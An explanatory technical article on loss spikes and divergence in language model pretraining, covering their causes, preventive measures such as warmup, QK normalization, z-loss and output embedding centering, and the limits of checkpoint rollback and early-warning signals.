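A loss spike is a sharp jump in a training loss that otherwise falls fairly smoothly. The loss may recover, or the run may diverge for good. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models with up to 375 billion weights, describes spikes as a recurrent problem in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Its developers scored each step by how abnormal the loss was relative to its recent history, and counted a spike when the score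 passed 5. In their 32-billion-weight model, only 52% of the spikes came in the first 40% of training, so a smooth start is weak evidence that the rest of the run will be smooth.

Researchers do not fully understand what causes loss spikes. *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (2026) distinguishes spikes from the ordinary small fluctuations in the loss. Two runs that use the same examples in the same order show the same small fluctuations, even if they start from different weights. Spikes depend on both the starting weights and the order of the data.

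*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) examines the worst prediction during a loss spike in a model with 162 million weights. The text broke off after "The Command", and the correct next token was "ery", for "Commandery". The model was almost certain that the next token was "ible", so its loss on the correct token was 610, whereas the average loss by the end of such runs was below 4. Replacing "Command" with a comma reduced the loss to 12.7. When the researchers left the worst 0.2% of tokens out of training, the large spikes disappeared, but the model learned less well. They concluded that the examples only expose a weakness already present in the weights or in the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes.

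Such weaknesses can do more damage in large runs, which have more layers through which an error can multiply and more steps over which a slow drift can add up. Small models fail in similar ways if researchers raise the learning rate well above normal, and most of the experiments below rely on this.

### Warmup and the edge of stability

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, compares a loss spike to a ball thrown out of a valley because its step is too long for the steepness of the sides. Learning-rate warmup reduces this danger early in training by starting with a very small learning rate and raising it over the first few percent of the steps.

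Suppose the sharpness S (the largest curvature) is 50 at the start. The limit on the learning rate, 2/S, is then 0.04, so training at 0.19 would diverge at once. If the run starts at 0.03 instead and the weights move to a region where the sharpness is 10, the limit rises to 0.2 and 0.19 becomes usable. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in small language models, whose sharpness fell during warmup.

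The warmup has to be long enough. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) found that warming up for 1–5% of training left the loss curves noisy, while 10% made them noticeably smoother. Its other runs used 20% to be safe.

Engineers adopted warmup before anyone had explained why it works. *Theoretical Analysis on how Learning Rate Warmup Accelerates Convergence* (2025) traces the practice back to at least 2016 and lists several proposed explanations. Besides the fall in sharpness, warmup may limit early changes to the deeper layers. It may also steady the step sizes of Adam, an optimizer used to train most language models, early in training when few gradients are available.

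Curvature usually climbs again after warmup, so warmup alone can't be relied on to prevent divergence. In 2018, researchers noticed that training moves into increasingly sharp regions, up to a level that depends on the learning rate and the batch size. The 2021 experiments on the edge of stability, where the sharpness hovers near 2/η, used small networks and computed each gradient from all the training data. Language models are trained on small random batches, usually with Adam, so it was unclear whether the finding applied to them.

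Adam has a different limit. It rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so the relevant curvature is the one that remains after this rescaling. Kalra and colleagues give the limit as

(2/η − γ) · (1 + β)/(1 − β),

where γ is the strength of weight decay (a steady pull of all weights toward zero) and β is the fraction of the running average of past gradients that Adam keeps at each step. With the common value β = 0.9, the second factor is 19. At η = 0.01 without weight decay, the limit is therefore 3,800 instead of 200.

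Measuring sharpness directly takes too much computation for a large model, so Kalra and colleagues estimate it from the step the optimizer is about to take. They try different lengths for that step until they find the shortest one that would raise the loss, which takes five or six evaluations of the loss. In saved checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights, sharpness dropped early in training and then rose for the rest of it. The learning rate was falling as sharpness rose, which raised the limit on sharpness as well.

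In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how close language model training comes to the limit of stability. They examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million weights. At each checkpoint, they replaced the true loss with its local quadratic approximation and simulated further training at several learning rates. The real training was stable. At many checkpoints, the simulation also stayed bounded at the learning rate in use, but it exploded at a slightly higher one. In one run, a 20% increase was enough.

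The edge of stability was common, but it disappeared in runs with small batches and after large cuts in the learning rate. After a moderate cut, the curvature could climb to the new limit, as in the 2021 experiments, but after a large enough cut it stayed well below the limit for the rest of the run. Lee and Lee add that the curvature rises only if its eventual level is higher than its starting level and the learning rate is low enough to allow the increase.

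Cai and colleagues also found a more basic problem with the quadratic approximation. In some directions the loss bends downward, so the curvature is negative. Any positive learning rate then makes the multiplier 1 − ηS greater than 1. With a curvature of −1 and η = 0.1, for example, it is 1.1. The approximation therefore predicts that every run will diverge. Real runs can avoid this because the shape of the loss changes as the weights move. The researchers found such directions in all the models they studied, and had to cancel their effect before testing for the edge of stability.

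Curvature above the simple limit of 2/η is poor evidence that a run is failing. In a small transformer, Farid measured curvatures 5% to 14% above 2/η in several directions, while the curvature along the step itself equaled 2/η. Curvature computed from all the data can also be misleading when each step uses only one small batch, according to *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026).

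The learning rate still matters. When Cai and colleagues raised its peak to 0.04, about ten times the highest rate their simulations could tolerate, the final loss was worse. Too low a rate makes training needlessly slow, so developers experiment to find a rate in between and use other measures to limit what can go wrong inside the network.

### Keeping attention scores small

A normalization layer rescales the numbers passed from one part of a network to the next, so that their overall size cannot grow from layer to layer. The common version, RMSNorm, divides each number by the root mean square of the list. The lists (3, 4) and (300, 400) both become about (0.85, 1.13). Many networks then multiply each entry by a trainable weight called a gain.

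Chen and colleagues trained five pairs of models. The two models in each pair had the same random seed and settings, but only one had adjustable gains. All five models without adjustable gains had brief loss spikes, while the five with them trained smoothly.

QK normalization applies the same operation inside attention. Attention layers let each token draw information from earlier tokens. They compute a query for the current token and a key for each earlier one, and the product of the two is the attention logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive weights that add up to 1. Without a limit on their size, queries and keys can keep growing during training until one token receives nearly all the attention, and a small change in the model's parameters can then shift it to another token.

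If a query and a key each have 128 entries and a root mean square of 1, each has length √128, so their dot product cannot exceed 128. Attention layers normally divide the dot product by √128, which limits the result to about 11.3. Among the weights, only the adjustable gains can raise this limit.

Marin, an open project that publishes its training records, learned the value of QK normalization in the middle of a run. Its 8-billion-weight model and a 70-billion-weight trial run had both trained stably without it, so the team left it out of a 32-billion-weight model. That run had many more spikes than the earlier ones, and by step 80,000 they had become unavoidable. Limiting or skipping large updates made the spikes milder but did not eliminate them.

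The team then added QK normalization and continued from the weights of step 80,000. The loss jumped once, because the rest of the network had adapted to the old attention scores, but it recovered within about 10 billion tokens, a small number for a run that had already used 2.7 trillion. The spikes disappeared. The team added QK normalization in response to a failure, but could have included it from the start as a preventive measure. Marin notes that the developers of Llama 3 seem to have trained much larger models without it, so careful tuning of other settings may also work. According to the blog post *QK-Clip*, QK normalization cannot be combined with multi-head latent attention, because it needs the queries and keys written out in full.

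### Keeping output logits small

Marin's unstable run already had another safeguard, called z-loss, but z-loss acts on the output logits and not on the attention logits. A language model's last layer gives every token in its vocabulary an output logit. Softmax turns them into probabilities,

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ)/Z, where Z = exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_V),

and V is the size of the vocabulary. The training loss is −log p for the correct token. Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the probabilities do not change and the ordinary loss does nothing to stop all the logits from drifting together.

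Google's researchers introduced z-loss in 2022 with their language model PaLM. It adds a penalty to the loss:

L = −log p(correct token) + λ(log Z)², usually with λ = 0.0001.

With a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens and every logit at zero, log Z is 10.8 and the penalty is about 0.012. If all the logits drift up to 100, the probabilities stay the same but the penalty rises to about 1.23, so lowering the logits again would reduce the loss substantially.

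*Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) points out that z-loss penalizes large positive logits more effectively than large negative ones. A single logit that drifts toward minus infinity hardly changes Z, so z-loss does not stop it. Soft-capping, which Google used in Gemma 2, limits logits in both directions. It replaces each logit z with 30 · tanh(z/30), so a logit of 3 stays at about 2.99 while one of 100 becomes 29.9. Unlike z-loss, which affects only training, soft-capping also changes the model itself.

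Stollenwerk and colleagues proposed acting on the source of the drift. The last layer stores a list of weights for each token, called its output embedding, and computes the token's logit by multiplying this embedding by the network's final internal state. The mean logit is therefore the mean embedding times that state. Centering subtracts the mean embedding from every embedding after each training step, which keeps the mean logit at zero without changing any probability. A softer version penalizes the size of the mean embedding.

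They compared the methods on models of 16 million to 221 million weights, at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. For each method, they measured how far the average loss over all seven rates exceeded the loss at the best rate. For the largest model, this gap was 0.412 without protection, 0.253 with weight decay, 0.109 with z-loss, 0.073 with soft-capping, 0.061 with centering and 0.056 with the softer version of centering. Some z-loss runs diverged at high learning rates. The researchers warn against reading much into small differences, because divergence is partly random.

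### Runs that fail after most of the work is done

Adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability, so these results do not explain why such a shift can harm a run or why removing it can help. Chen and colleagues found that both effects come from the rounding of numbers.

In one experiment on a failure they call a time-bomb spike, researchers trained models with 404 million weights on 96 billion tokens, about 12 times the amount that makes the best use of computing power at that size. Developers often train past this point. Two runs with different learning rates had nearly the same loss for most of training. Then the run with the higher rate stopped improving, and its loss climbed and did not recover. Every model had QK normalization, so attention logits did not cause the failure. Every model also had adjustable gains, which had prevented the brief spikes but did not prevent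 this one.

The drift in the mean embedding comes from Adam. The gradient for the last layer is proportional to pᵢ − yᵢ for each token, where yᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. Both the p's and the y's add up to 1, so the gradients add up to zero across the vocabulary. An optimizer that takes steps in proportion to the gradient does not move the mean embedding.

Adam instead divides each weight's step by the usual size of its gradient, which enlarges the steps for rare tokens. Suppose three tokens have gradients of 0.6, −0.5 and −0.1, which add up to zero. Dividing them by their usual sizes, say 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, gives 1, −1 and −1, which add up to −1, so the mean moves a little at each step. A higher learning rate enlarges these movements, and a longer run gives them more time to accumulate.

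This would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Most large runs use BF16, a 16-bit format, for much of their arithmetic because it is fast and saves memory. It keeps only eight significant binary digits, so neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart between 1 and 2 but 8 apart between 1,024 and 2,048. Two logits of 0 and 1 give probabilities of 27% and 73%. If both drift down by 1,025, they become −1,025 and −1,024. BF16 rounds both to −1,024, so the probabilities become 50% each, and later steps of the calculation cannot recover the difference.

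To test this explanation, the researchers varied only the last layer's precision. They trained models with 28 million weights on 16 billion tokens, using three setups. The first kept the last layer in FP32, a 32-bit format. The second, which is the usual practice, stored the layer's weights in FP32 but calculated in BF16. The third used BF16 for both. The table shows how many of five runs developed a time-bomb spike at each peak learning rate. A dash means they reported no result.

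| Precision of the last layer | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | – | – | – | – | 0 of 5 |
| BF16 calculation, FP32 storage | – | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| BF16 calculation and storage | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The researchers also recalculated the logits in FP32 from the same internal state and measured the error in the BF16 values. This error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure.

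The logits grew in the stable FP32 runs too, so an alarm based on their size alone would have been triggered in both stable and failing runs. Stability depends on how large their mean is compared with their spread, and whether the number format can still represent the differences between them.

Chen and colleagues then tried their own preventive measure, keeping Adam for most of the network but training the last layer with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which averages recent gradients but does not rescale each weight separately. The gradients then still add up to zero, so the mean does not change. This measure, z-loss and centering each prevented the failure in all five runs with the usual mixture of formats, and all three kept the rounding error low.

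Engineers had used z-loss for about four years by then and already suspected rounding, of which Stollenwerk and colleagues repeat a worked example from 2022. Z-loss changes the loss, centering changes the weights and the new method changes the optimizer, but only these measurements showed that all three limit the same error. A preventive measure can evidently work for years before anyone knows which quantity it has to control. Until they know this, developers cannot easily tell when it will stop working or which other measures merely duplicate it.

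The precision experiment is the strongest part of the case because it changed only the rounding. The evidence for the shared mechanism is weaker, since all three measures also stop the logits from growing. The researchers showed the delayed failure only in the models with 28 million and 404 million weights. They tested a 1.4-billion-weight model only for brief spikes, with one run per method. All these runs used unusually high learning rates. Weight decay would have postponed the delayed failure, but the runs that showed it used none. Chen and colleagues accept that the results may not fully carry over to ordinary large runs. However, Marin saw something similar in its 8-billion-weight model, which diverged late in training at a low learning rate, and a small z-loss stopped the last layer from growing.

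### Keeping layers from stretching in one direction

*MSign* (Ren, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to prevent a different failure, in which the gradient suddenly explodes. Each layer's weights form a matrix that stretches its input by different amounts, called singular values, in different directions. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. A matrix with four singular values of 1 has a stable rank of 4, while one with singular values of 2, 0, 0 and 0 has a stable rank of 1. Both matrices have the same overall size, but the largest stretch is twice as great in the second.

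In a model with 5 million weights, Ren and colleagues saw the stable rank fall sharply before training collapsed, while neighbouring layers began to stretch in matching directions, so their effects multiplied instead of partly cancelling. They proved that if each of L layers stretches by at least M, and a measures how well neighbouring layers line up (1 means perfectly), the whole network stretches by at least (aM)ᴸ/a. With a = 0.9, M = 1.3 and 24 layers, this lower bound is about 48. Such aligned stretching can be enough to cause an explosion, but the researchers do not claim that it causes every failure.

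To keep training from diverging, MSign sets all the nonzero singular values of a weight matrix equal every 100 steps, then scales the matrix back to its former overall size. Ren and colleagues tested it on four models that failed with Adam alone, and none of them failed with MSign.

| Model | Step at which training with Adam failed | Loss of speed with MSign |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million weights | about 30,000 | none measurable |
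| 40 million | about 50,000 | 6.7% |
| 1 billion | about 2,000 | 6.2% |
| 3 billion, of which 1 billion active per token | about 3,000 | 4.6% |

The added arithmetic alone should slow training by less than 0.1%. The rest of the slowdown comes from moving data between processors and interrupting calculations that normally run without a break.

MSign had to be applied to the attention layers, since applying it only to the other large layers did not prevent the failure in either of the two smaller models. It worked at intervals from 10 to 10,000 steps, although the loss in the 5-million-weight model became erratic at 10,000. At 100,000, both smaller models failed. The main experiments compared MSign only with Adam, so the results do not show whether it is better than QK normalization or z-loss.

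### What prevention costs

Lowering the learning rate is the simplest way to make training more stable, but it can greatly slow progress in flat directions. In a network with a curvature of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, the error in the flat direction falls to a tenth of its initial value in about 120 steps at a learning rate of η = 0.19. At η = 0.019, it takes about 1,200. One conclusion in Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* is that a high learning rate is important.

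Other measures let a run use higher learning rates but have drawbacks. Calculating the last layer in FP32 is the most direct remedy for rounding error but also the most demanding, because processors handle FP32 much more slowly and the logits take up twice the memory. Chen and colleagues' method uses slightly less memory than Adam but needs a separately tuned learning rate and a higher momentum than usual. In a model with 162 million weights at a peak rate of 0.1, it reached a loss of 3.926 with the common momentum of 0.9 and 3.683 with 0.99. Plain Adam did better than either at that rate, with 3.642. The new method achieved a lower loss than Adam only at higher rates, where Adam eventually failed.

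A method that prevents divergence at one model size or learning rate may fail at another. In the same series of tests, on models without adjustable gains, z-loss prevented lasting divergence in the 162-million-weight model up to a learning rate of 0.175 but failed at 0.21. In the 404-million-weight model, it worked at 0.21 but failed at 0.25. A variant of centering that works on each token's update separately was stable at every rate in the smaller model but diverged at two of the seven in the larger one. Size alone also does not predict which runs need QK normalization. One Marin run needed it, although a smaller and a larger model had trained without it.

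Chen and colleagues also trained the 28-million-weight model on 4, 8, 12 and 16 billion tokens, and the shorter runs ended before the severe late growth of the logits appeared. A developer who tests a recipe in a short run can therefore miss a fault that would ruin the full run.

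## How well does it work to wait for a loss spike and then roll back?

Short tests can miss faults that appear only late in training, so developers also need a way to respond when a long run fails. Usually, once an engineer or an automatic monitor detects a loss spike, the engineer restores a checkpoint from before the spike, often skips or reorders the data from around that point, and resumes training.

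### Where the practice comes from

*COPUS* (2026), a paper on changing the batch size during training, reports that the largest version of Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, had roughly 20 loss spikes. The developers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the batch that had triggered it. The paper also reports that the developers of OPT, another large language model, had similar trouble and lowered the learning rate before restarting.

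PaLM's loss spikes apparently occurred only when the model trained on a certain batch while its weights were in a certain state. Chen and colleagues point out that the spikes did not return when PaLM's developers trained on the same batches from different checkpoints, so bad data alone does not explain them. Changing either the batch or the weights could be enough to avoid a spike.

Some later teams stopped rolling back after every spike, because many spikes are narrow and end on their own within a few steps. *COPUS* explains one kind. When the batch size increases during a run, the learning rate increases with it. Adam scales its steps by a running average of past squared gradients, which for a few steps still reflects the smaller batches. The steps are too large until the average catches up, and then the spike ends. Rolling back after a narrow spike would only waste the training done since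 the checkpoint, so newer monitors react only to wide spikes, where the loss stays high.

### Measuring a spike

*K2-Horizon* contains a detailed record of how rollback works in practice, because its developers counted the spikes in the training they discarded as well as in the training they kept. They scored the loss at each step with the formula

z = (y − m) / (1.4826 · MAD).

Here y is the loss at that step and m is the median loss over a trailing window as long as 1% of the run. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between the losses in that window and their running median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the fluctuations follow a bell curve. Medians work well here because an earlier spike barely changes them, while it would raise an average enough that the next spike could be missed.

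A spike episode starts when z passes 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps in a row. In one example from the 375-billion-weight model, the loss jumped from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, a z of about 15, and training continued unaffected. That z implies a usual fluctuation of about 0.012, so any loss above roughly 0.95 would have counted as a spike.

The developers used this score to count spikes after the run. During the run, they relied on a simpler monitor that checked the recent losses every 30 minutes. It rolled training back to a checkpoint if ten consecutive losses were above 0.97 and at least one of them was above 1.2. The brief jump to 1.07 met neither condition. A looser test, which required five consecutive losses above 0.95 and at least one above 0.99, only notified the engineers.

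The right value for fixed limits like these depends on the normal level of the loss. The average loss was 0.88 at the end of phase 1 of training, rose to 1.10 when phase 2 began with a new mixture of data, and was still 0.98 when phase 2 ended. A loss of 0.97 is clearly abnormal in phase 1 but below average in phase 2, so engineers have to adjust the limit whenever the normal level shifts.

### What the rollbacks achieved

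The developers saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps and normally responded to a spike by resuming from the latest one. While training the 375-billion-weight model, they returned to an earlier checkpoint than that 40 times, 35 of them after a spike. The table counts only these deeper rollbacks. "Kept" spikes occurred in the training that led to the finished model, and "discarded" spikes occurred in training that the developers undid by returning to a checkpoint.

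| Model | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps | Deepest rollback (steps) | Spikes kept | Spikes discarded | Share discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion weights | 3 | 0.5 | 6,005 | 65 | 2 | 3% |
| 3.7 billion | 1 | 0.1 | 453 | 225 | 1 | 0.4% |
| 7 billion | 43 | 3.9 | 22,124 | 403 | 106 | 21% |
| 32 billion | 13 | 1.2 | 2,747 | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 36 billion | 5 | 0.5 | 2,072 | 30 | 3 | 9% |
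| 375 billion, phase 1 | 29 | 13.8 | 4,217 | 83 | 184 | 69% |
| 375 billion, phase 2 | 11 | 4.6 | 3,761 | 71 | 38 | 35% |

The largest model trained on about 34 million tokens per step, so its longest rollback discarded training on about 141 billion tokens, or 2% of phase 1. Returning to the latest checkpoint loses at most 250 steps, about 0.1% of that phase.

One rollback worked as the developers intended. The loss began to climb at step 84,114, rising from about 0.9 to 5.4. It stayed above 2 for 151 steps and had still not returned to normal more than 400 steps after the climb began. The developers resumed from step 82,001, and this time the run passed the same steps without a spike.

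The 69% does not mean that rollback cured 69% of the spikes in phase 1, because if a replay of the same steps spiked again and the developers discarded it too, both spikes counted. The developers also did not continue the discarded branches to see how many would have recovered. Many probably would have, judging by the spikes that the developers did not roll back. The finished models went through 977 of these spikes during training, and the model with 3.7 billion weights had 225 with only one rollback. In phase 1 of the largest model, half of the spikes that were kept lasted four steps or fewer.

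### A stretch that kept failing

Near step 199,555 of phase 1, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. When the run resumed from step 199,500, the loss spiked again at nearly the same place. Of ten such attempts, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps.

The developers then went back to step 196,000 and repeated 3,500 steps, or about 117 billion tokens. This replay got past the difficult point, and so did four later attempts that started from step 199,500. But new spikes appeared near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. The developers resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times, but the run got past the last spike only after they went back another 500 steps, to step 200,000.

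*K2-Horizon* does not explain why going back further helped. Replays are not exact copies, since the spikes in the failed attempts began at slightly different steps and one attempt escaped. A longer replay may give small differences more time to grow, so that the weights are different when training reaches the difficult point. That would also explain why the trouble moved to a later step, since the new path would avoid one bad combination of weights and data but leave the model prone to others.

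The forty attempts from step 200,500 also affect the figures for phase 1. If most of them ended in a spike, they account for about a fifth of the 184 discarded episodes.

The developers deliberately set no limit on how often the monitor could return to the same checkpoint. Repeated failures at one step alerted an engineer, who decided how far back to go. The system could therefore handle an isolated spike automatically, but a recurring one needed human judgment.

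### Too little warning to act sooner

The developers also tested whether they could have predicted the spikes from the gradient norm, which measures the overall size of the gradient. They modelled the chance that a spike would begin at each step, accounting for the time since the last spike or restart and the number of recent spikes.

The gradient norm clearly helped predict a spike only in the last ten steps before it. When the logarithm of the gradient norm was one standard deviation higher over those steps, the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high in phase 1 and 1.8 times as high in phase 2. High values 11 to 100 steps before a spike did not measurably improve the prediction. The developers do not treat a rise in the last ten steps as an independent warning, because it may already be part of the spike.

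Loss spikes are also so rare that they remain unlikely even when their odds double. The kept part of phase 1 had 83 spikes in 210,000 steps, or about one in 2,500. Multiplying the odds by 1.9 raises that to about one in 1,300, so an alarm at this level would nearly always be false. Other signals may give earlier warning, but with only the gradient norm to go on, the developers had little choice except to wait for a spike and respond.

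Gradient clipping was used throughout training. It shrinks any gradient whose norm exceeds a set value, here 1.0, before the gradient changes the weights. Clipping affected about 1.5% of the steps in phase 1 and 0.5% in phase 2, but the loss still spiked.

They suspect the learning rate, which stayed at its peak throughout the pretraining of every model but the smallest. The smallest model's rate fell steadily, and 91% of its spikes came in the first 40% of the run, compared with 43% to 67% for the others. The smallest model also differed in its size and data, so the learning rate may not explain the difference.

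### Skipping the data that triggers a spike

Chen and colleagues tested whether removing the data that triggers a spike solves the problem. They used small models that spiked often because they had no adjustable gains in their normalization layers and were trained at a high learning rate. Whenever the loss on a batch was more than 7 standard deviations from its level over the last 1,000 steps, they skipped that batch and restored an earlier state of the optimizer. The loss soon spiked again, whether they went back one optimizer state or two.

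Their other filter, which left out the 0.2% of tokens with the highest losses, hid the spikes but slowed learning. It selected these tokens by comparing each token's loss with the token losses of the previous 256 steps. The tokens it left out followed no pattern that a developer could use to clean the data in advance.

When a loss spike began, the mean output logit swung sharply, and it soon swung again after a batch was skipped. The researchers therefore think batch skipping only treats a symptom. Adjustable gains had largely removed the spikes without any filtering.

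This test rolled back only one or two optimizer states, while the developers of PaLM and *K2-Horizon* rolled back a hundred steps or several thousand, so it does not show that a deeper rollback would have failed. But it is consistent with what happened near step 199,500, where short rollbacks kept leading to the same spike.

### Checking an update before accepting it

With a checkpoint every 250 steps, a bad update can do damage before anyone undoes it. *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (Or, 2026) proposes checking each update before accepting it. The controller keeps a copy of the last accepted weights and optimizer state. It also keeps a moving average of the loss on a probe, a fixed set of 16 examples that the optimizer never trains on.

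At each step, the optimizer proposes new weights in the usual way, and the controller measures the probe loss they would give. It accepts the update if

probe loss − moving average ≤ ε,

where ε is a tolerance chosen by the engineer. After accepting an update, the controller saves the new weights and optimizer state as its safe copy and moves the average slightly toward the new probe loss. If the difference is greater than ε, it restores the safe copy and leaves the average alone.

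Suppose the average is 1.00, ε is 0.2, and the average moves a tenth of the way toward each accepted value. The controller accepts an update that would give a probe loss of 1.05, and the average becomes 1.005. If the next update would give a probe loss of 3.4, the controller discards it.

Restoring the optimizer state matters as much as restoring the weights. Adam bases each step on running averages of past gradients, so a huge gradient left in those averages would distort the next steps even if the weights had been restored.

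Or proves that no accepted update can raise the probe loss more than ε above the moving average. The proof follows directly from the acceptance rule, so it needs no assumptions about the shape of the loss, but it also guarantees little about a whole run. Each accepted update can raise the average, which allows the next update to raise the loss further. Or's bound for the whole run is the starting loss plus ε for every step taken, so with ε = 0.2 it allows a rise of 50 after 250 steps. The actual worst case in this example is lower because the average rises by at most 0.02 per step, but the loss could still rise gradually by about 5.2 without a single rejection.

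In experiments repeated with 20 random seeds, Or trained an image classifier and a small character-level language model for 250 steps each. To cause a failure on purpose, Or multiplied the gradients by 300 for ten steps, starting at step 120. Without the controller, the classifier's loss jumped and then recovered slowly, by amounts that varied a lot between seeds. The controller lowered the peak and sped up recovery. A simpler rule based on the training loss reacted later and raised many false alarms, because that loss changes with every batch.

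These failures were easy for a rollback to handle because they came from outside the model, were large, and ended by themselves after ten steps. The controller only had to keep the weights unchanged until then. If the weakness is in the weights, as it was in Chen and colleagues' models, the safe copy contains it too. A limit on gradient size might also have blocked gradients 300 times too large, but Or's paper reports no comparison with one.

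With batches of 128 examples, a check on 16 should add roughly 4% to the computation, assuming that making predictions takes a third as much computation as a full training step. Keeping the safe copy is a bigger problem for a large model. With 375 billion weights, the copy would fill about 4.5 terabytes in 32-bit format, including Adam's two running averages, and the controller would have to update it after every accepted step. To save computation, Or suggests checking less often, but a bad update could then happen between two checks.

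Or presents the controller as a recovery method, in contrast to preventive ones. The controller responds to a destructive update, but it also prevents the run from continuing with damaged weights, so it is also a form of triggered prevention.

### Turning a response into a standing rule

After a training failure, a developer can add a rule to help prevent another. In *Reactive Optimizers*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave this job to an AI agent based on the language model Claude Opus 5.5. While a network trains, the agent rewrites two programs, one that measures how training is going and one that updates the weights.

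In one experiment, the researchers trained an image classifier and, without telling the agent, replaced the images and labels with random ones during four stretches of the run. The first stretch lowered test accuracy by 50 percentage points and the second by 66, about as much as in runs without an agent. Over this period the agent tried reducing the influence of high losses, then switched to clipping, and finally wrote a gate that holds back any batch whose loss is far above that of recent clean ones. After it had tuned the gate, the third stretch lowered accuracy by 12 points and the fourth did not lower it at all. The runs without an agent still lost between 28 and 76 points each time, even with clipping or an optimizer designed for stability.

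The gate and the rule that failed in Chen and colleagues' experiment both skip batches with unusually high loss. The gate worked here because random labels caused the damage, and it kept them out. In the language models, the skipped text was ordinary and the fault was in the network. An engineer cannot tell these cases apart from a high loss alone, but skipping the batch and watching whether the spike comes back gives some evidence about the cause.

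Bai and colleagues ran most of their experiments only once and tested only one, obvious kind of corruption, so the gate might do worse against subtler errors. The agent also needed two serious failures before it had a working rule. It is often too slow to catch a spike in progress, so its value is in preparing the run for the next one. In one set of runs, where training continued while the agent chose its changes, they took effect a median of 65 updates later, by which time a typical spike in *K2-Horizon* would have been over.

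Teams training large language models have also responded to loss spikes by hand. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a model that began training with no limit on the outputs of its SwiGLU layers, which multiply two signals together. After obvious loss spikes, its developers found abnormally large values in the last few layers and began to clip them. The loss rose briefly, then fell quickly, and eventually dropped below that of a run without clipping. This comparison is better evidence that clipping helped than the absence of further spikes would be.

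### When a rollback is enough

Unlike most other repairs, rollback can restore the run exactly, provided the checkpoint includes the optimizer state, and the developer can try again as often as the budget allows. Waiting for the failure wastes only time and computing power, and little of either if the spike is isolated and does not return. In that case, there may be nothing else to fix.

A spike that keeps returning is a sign that its cause is still there. Marin's 32-billion-weight model is a clear example. Its developers tightened the limit on the gradient norm from 1.0 to 0.2 at step 56,400, and later limited the size of the updates as well. They also skipped steps that deviated from the previous 128 by more than two standard deviations. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) adds that they rebuilt the optimizer's stored averages and switched to other optimizers. The spikes ended only after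 they added QK normalization.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that simple rollbacks restored the run for a while but did not stop spikes from recurring. The developers therefore combined rollbacks with a temporary change in routing. The model is a mixture of experts, in which a routing network sends each token to a few of many smaller networks. After a spike, the system goes back a short way and, for a limited period, uses routing choices calculated in advance, so that the routing no longer changes in step with the rest of the network. It then returns to normal training. The developers also capped the two signals in each SwiGLU layer at 10 throughout the run. The combination added almost no overhead to training because the special routing was active only after a spike.

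Slow faults are the hardest to repair by rolling back. In the delayed failures that Chen and colleagues studied, the output logits drifted for most of the run before rounding errors ruined the predictions. A checkpoint from just before the loss began to rise already contains nearly all of that drift, so training would soon fail again. Even with a much earlier checkpoint, the developer would have to change the training setup to limit the drift or the rounding error before continuing.

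## Can a training failure be seen coming early enough to stop it?

Rolling back does little against a fault that has been building up for most of a run, so developers would rather catch it while it is still growing. This approach, called triggered prevention, needs a warning that comes early enough and an action that still works at that point.

### Slower recovery as a warning sign

The general theory of early warning rests on an effect called critical slowing down. A system close to losing its stability recovers more slowly from small disturbances, and an observer can measure this before anything fails. Ecologists and climate scientists look for it in lakes, forests and ocean currents that may be near a tipping point.

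In the one-weight example with a curvature of 10, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 10η. At η = 0.15 the multiplier is −0.5, and a disturbance shrinks to a tenth of its size in three or four steps. This takes 22 steps at η = 0.19 and about 230 at η = 0.199. At η = 0.2 the disturbance never shrinks.

Noise constantly disturbs the system, so nobody has to do so deliberately. If each step multiplies the error by a and adds random noise with variance s², the variance of the error settles at s²/(1 − a²). That is 1.3s² for a = −0.5, 5.3s² for −0.9 and 50s² for −0.99. The correlation between consecutive errors equals a. Larger swings and a stronger correlation are therefore both warning signs. In gradient descent the correlation approaches −1 because the weight overshoots the minimum at every step, whereas in a lake that recovers more and more slowly, it approaches +1.

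The theory assumes that the system approaches its limit slowly, under many small disturbances. A single batch that moves the weights far in one step gives no such warning. Noisier data raise the variance even when stability has not changed. When recovery takes 230 steps, a monitor needs a window much longer than that to estimate the correlation, and the run may cross the limit before the window ends.

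In neural networks, slow recovery cannot serve as an alarm by itself, because many healthy runs, including many of those that Cai and colleagues examined, settle at the edge of stability, where recovery is always slow.

### Warnings in small models

In *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation ...*, Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026) tested more than 20 warning rules on small transformers that learned to add numbers modulo 97, where 60 + 50 gives 13, the remainder after dividing 110 by 97. The loss of these models has sudden spikes of at least tenfold.

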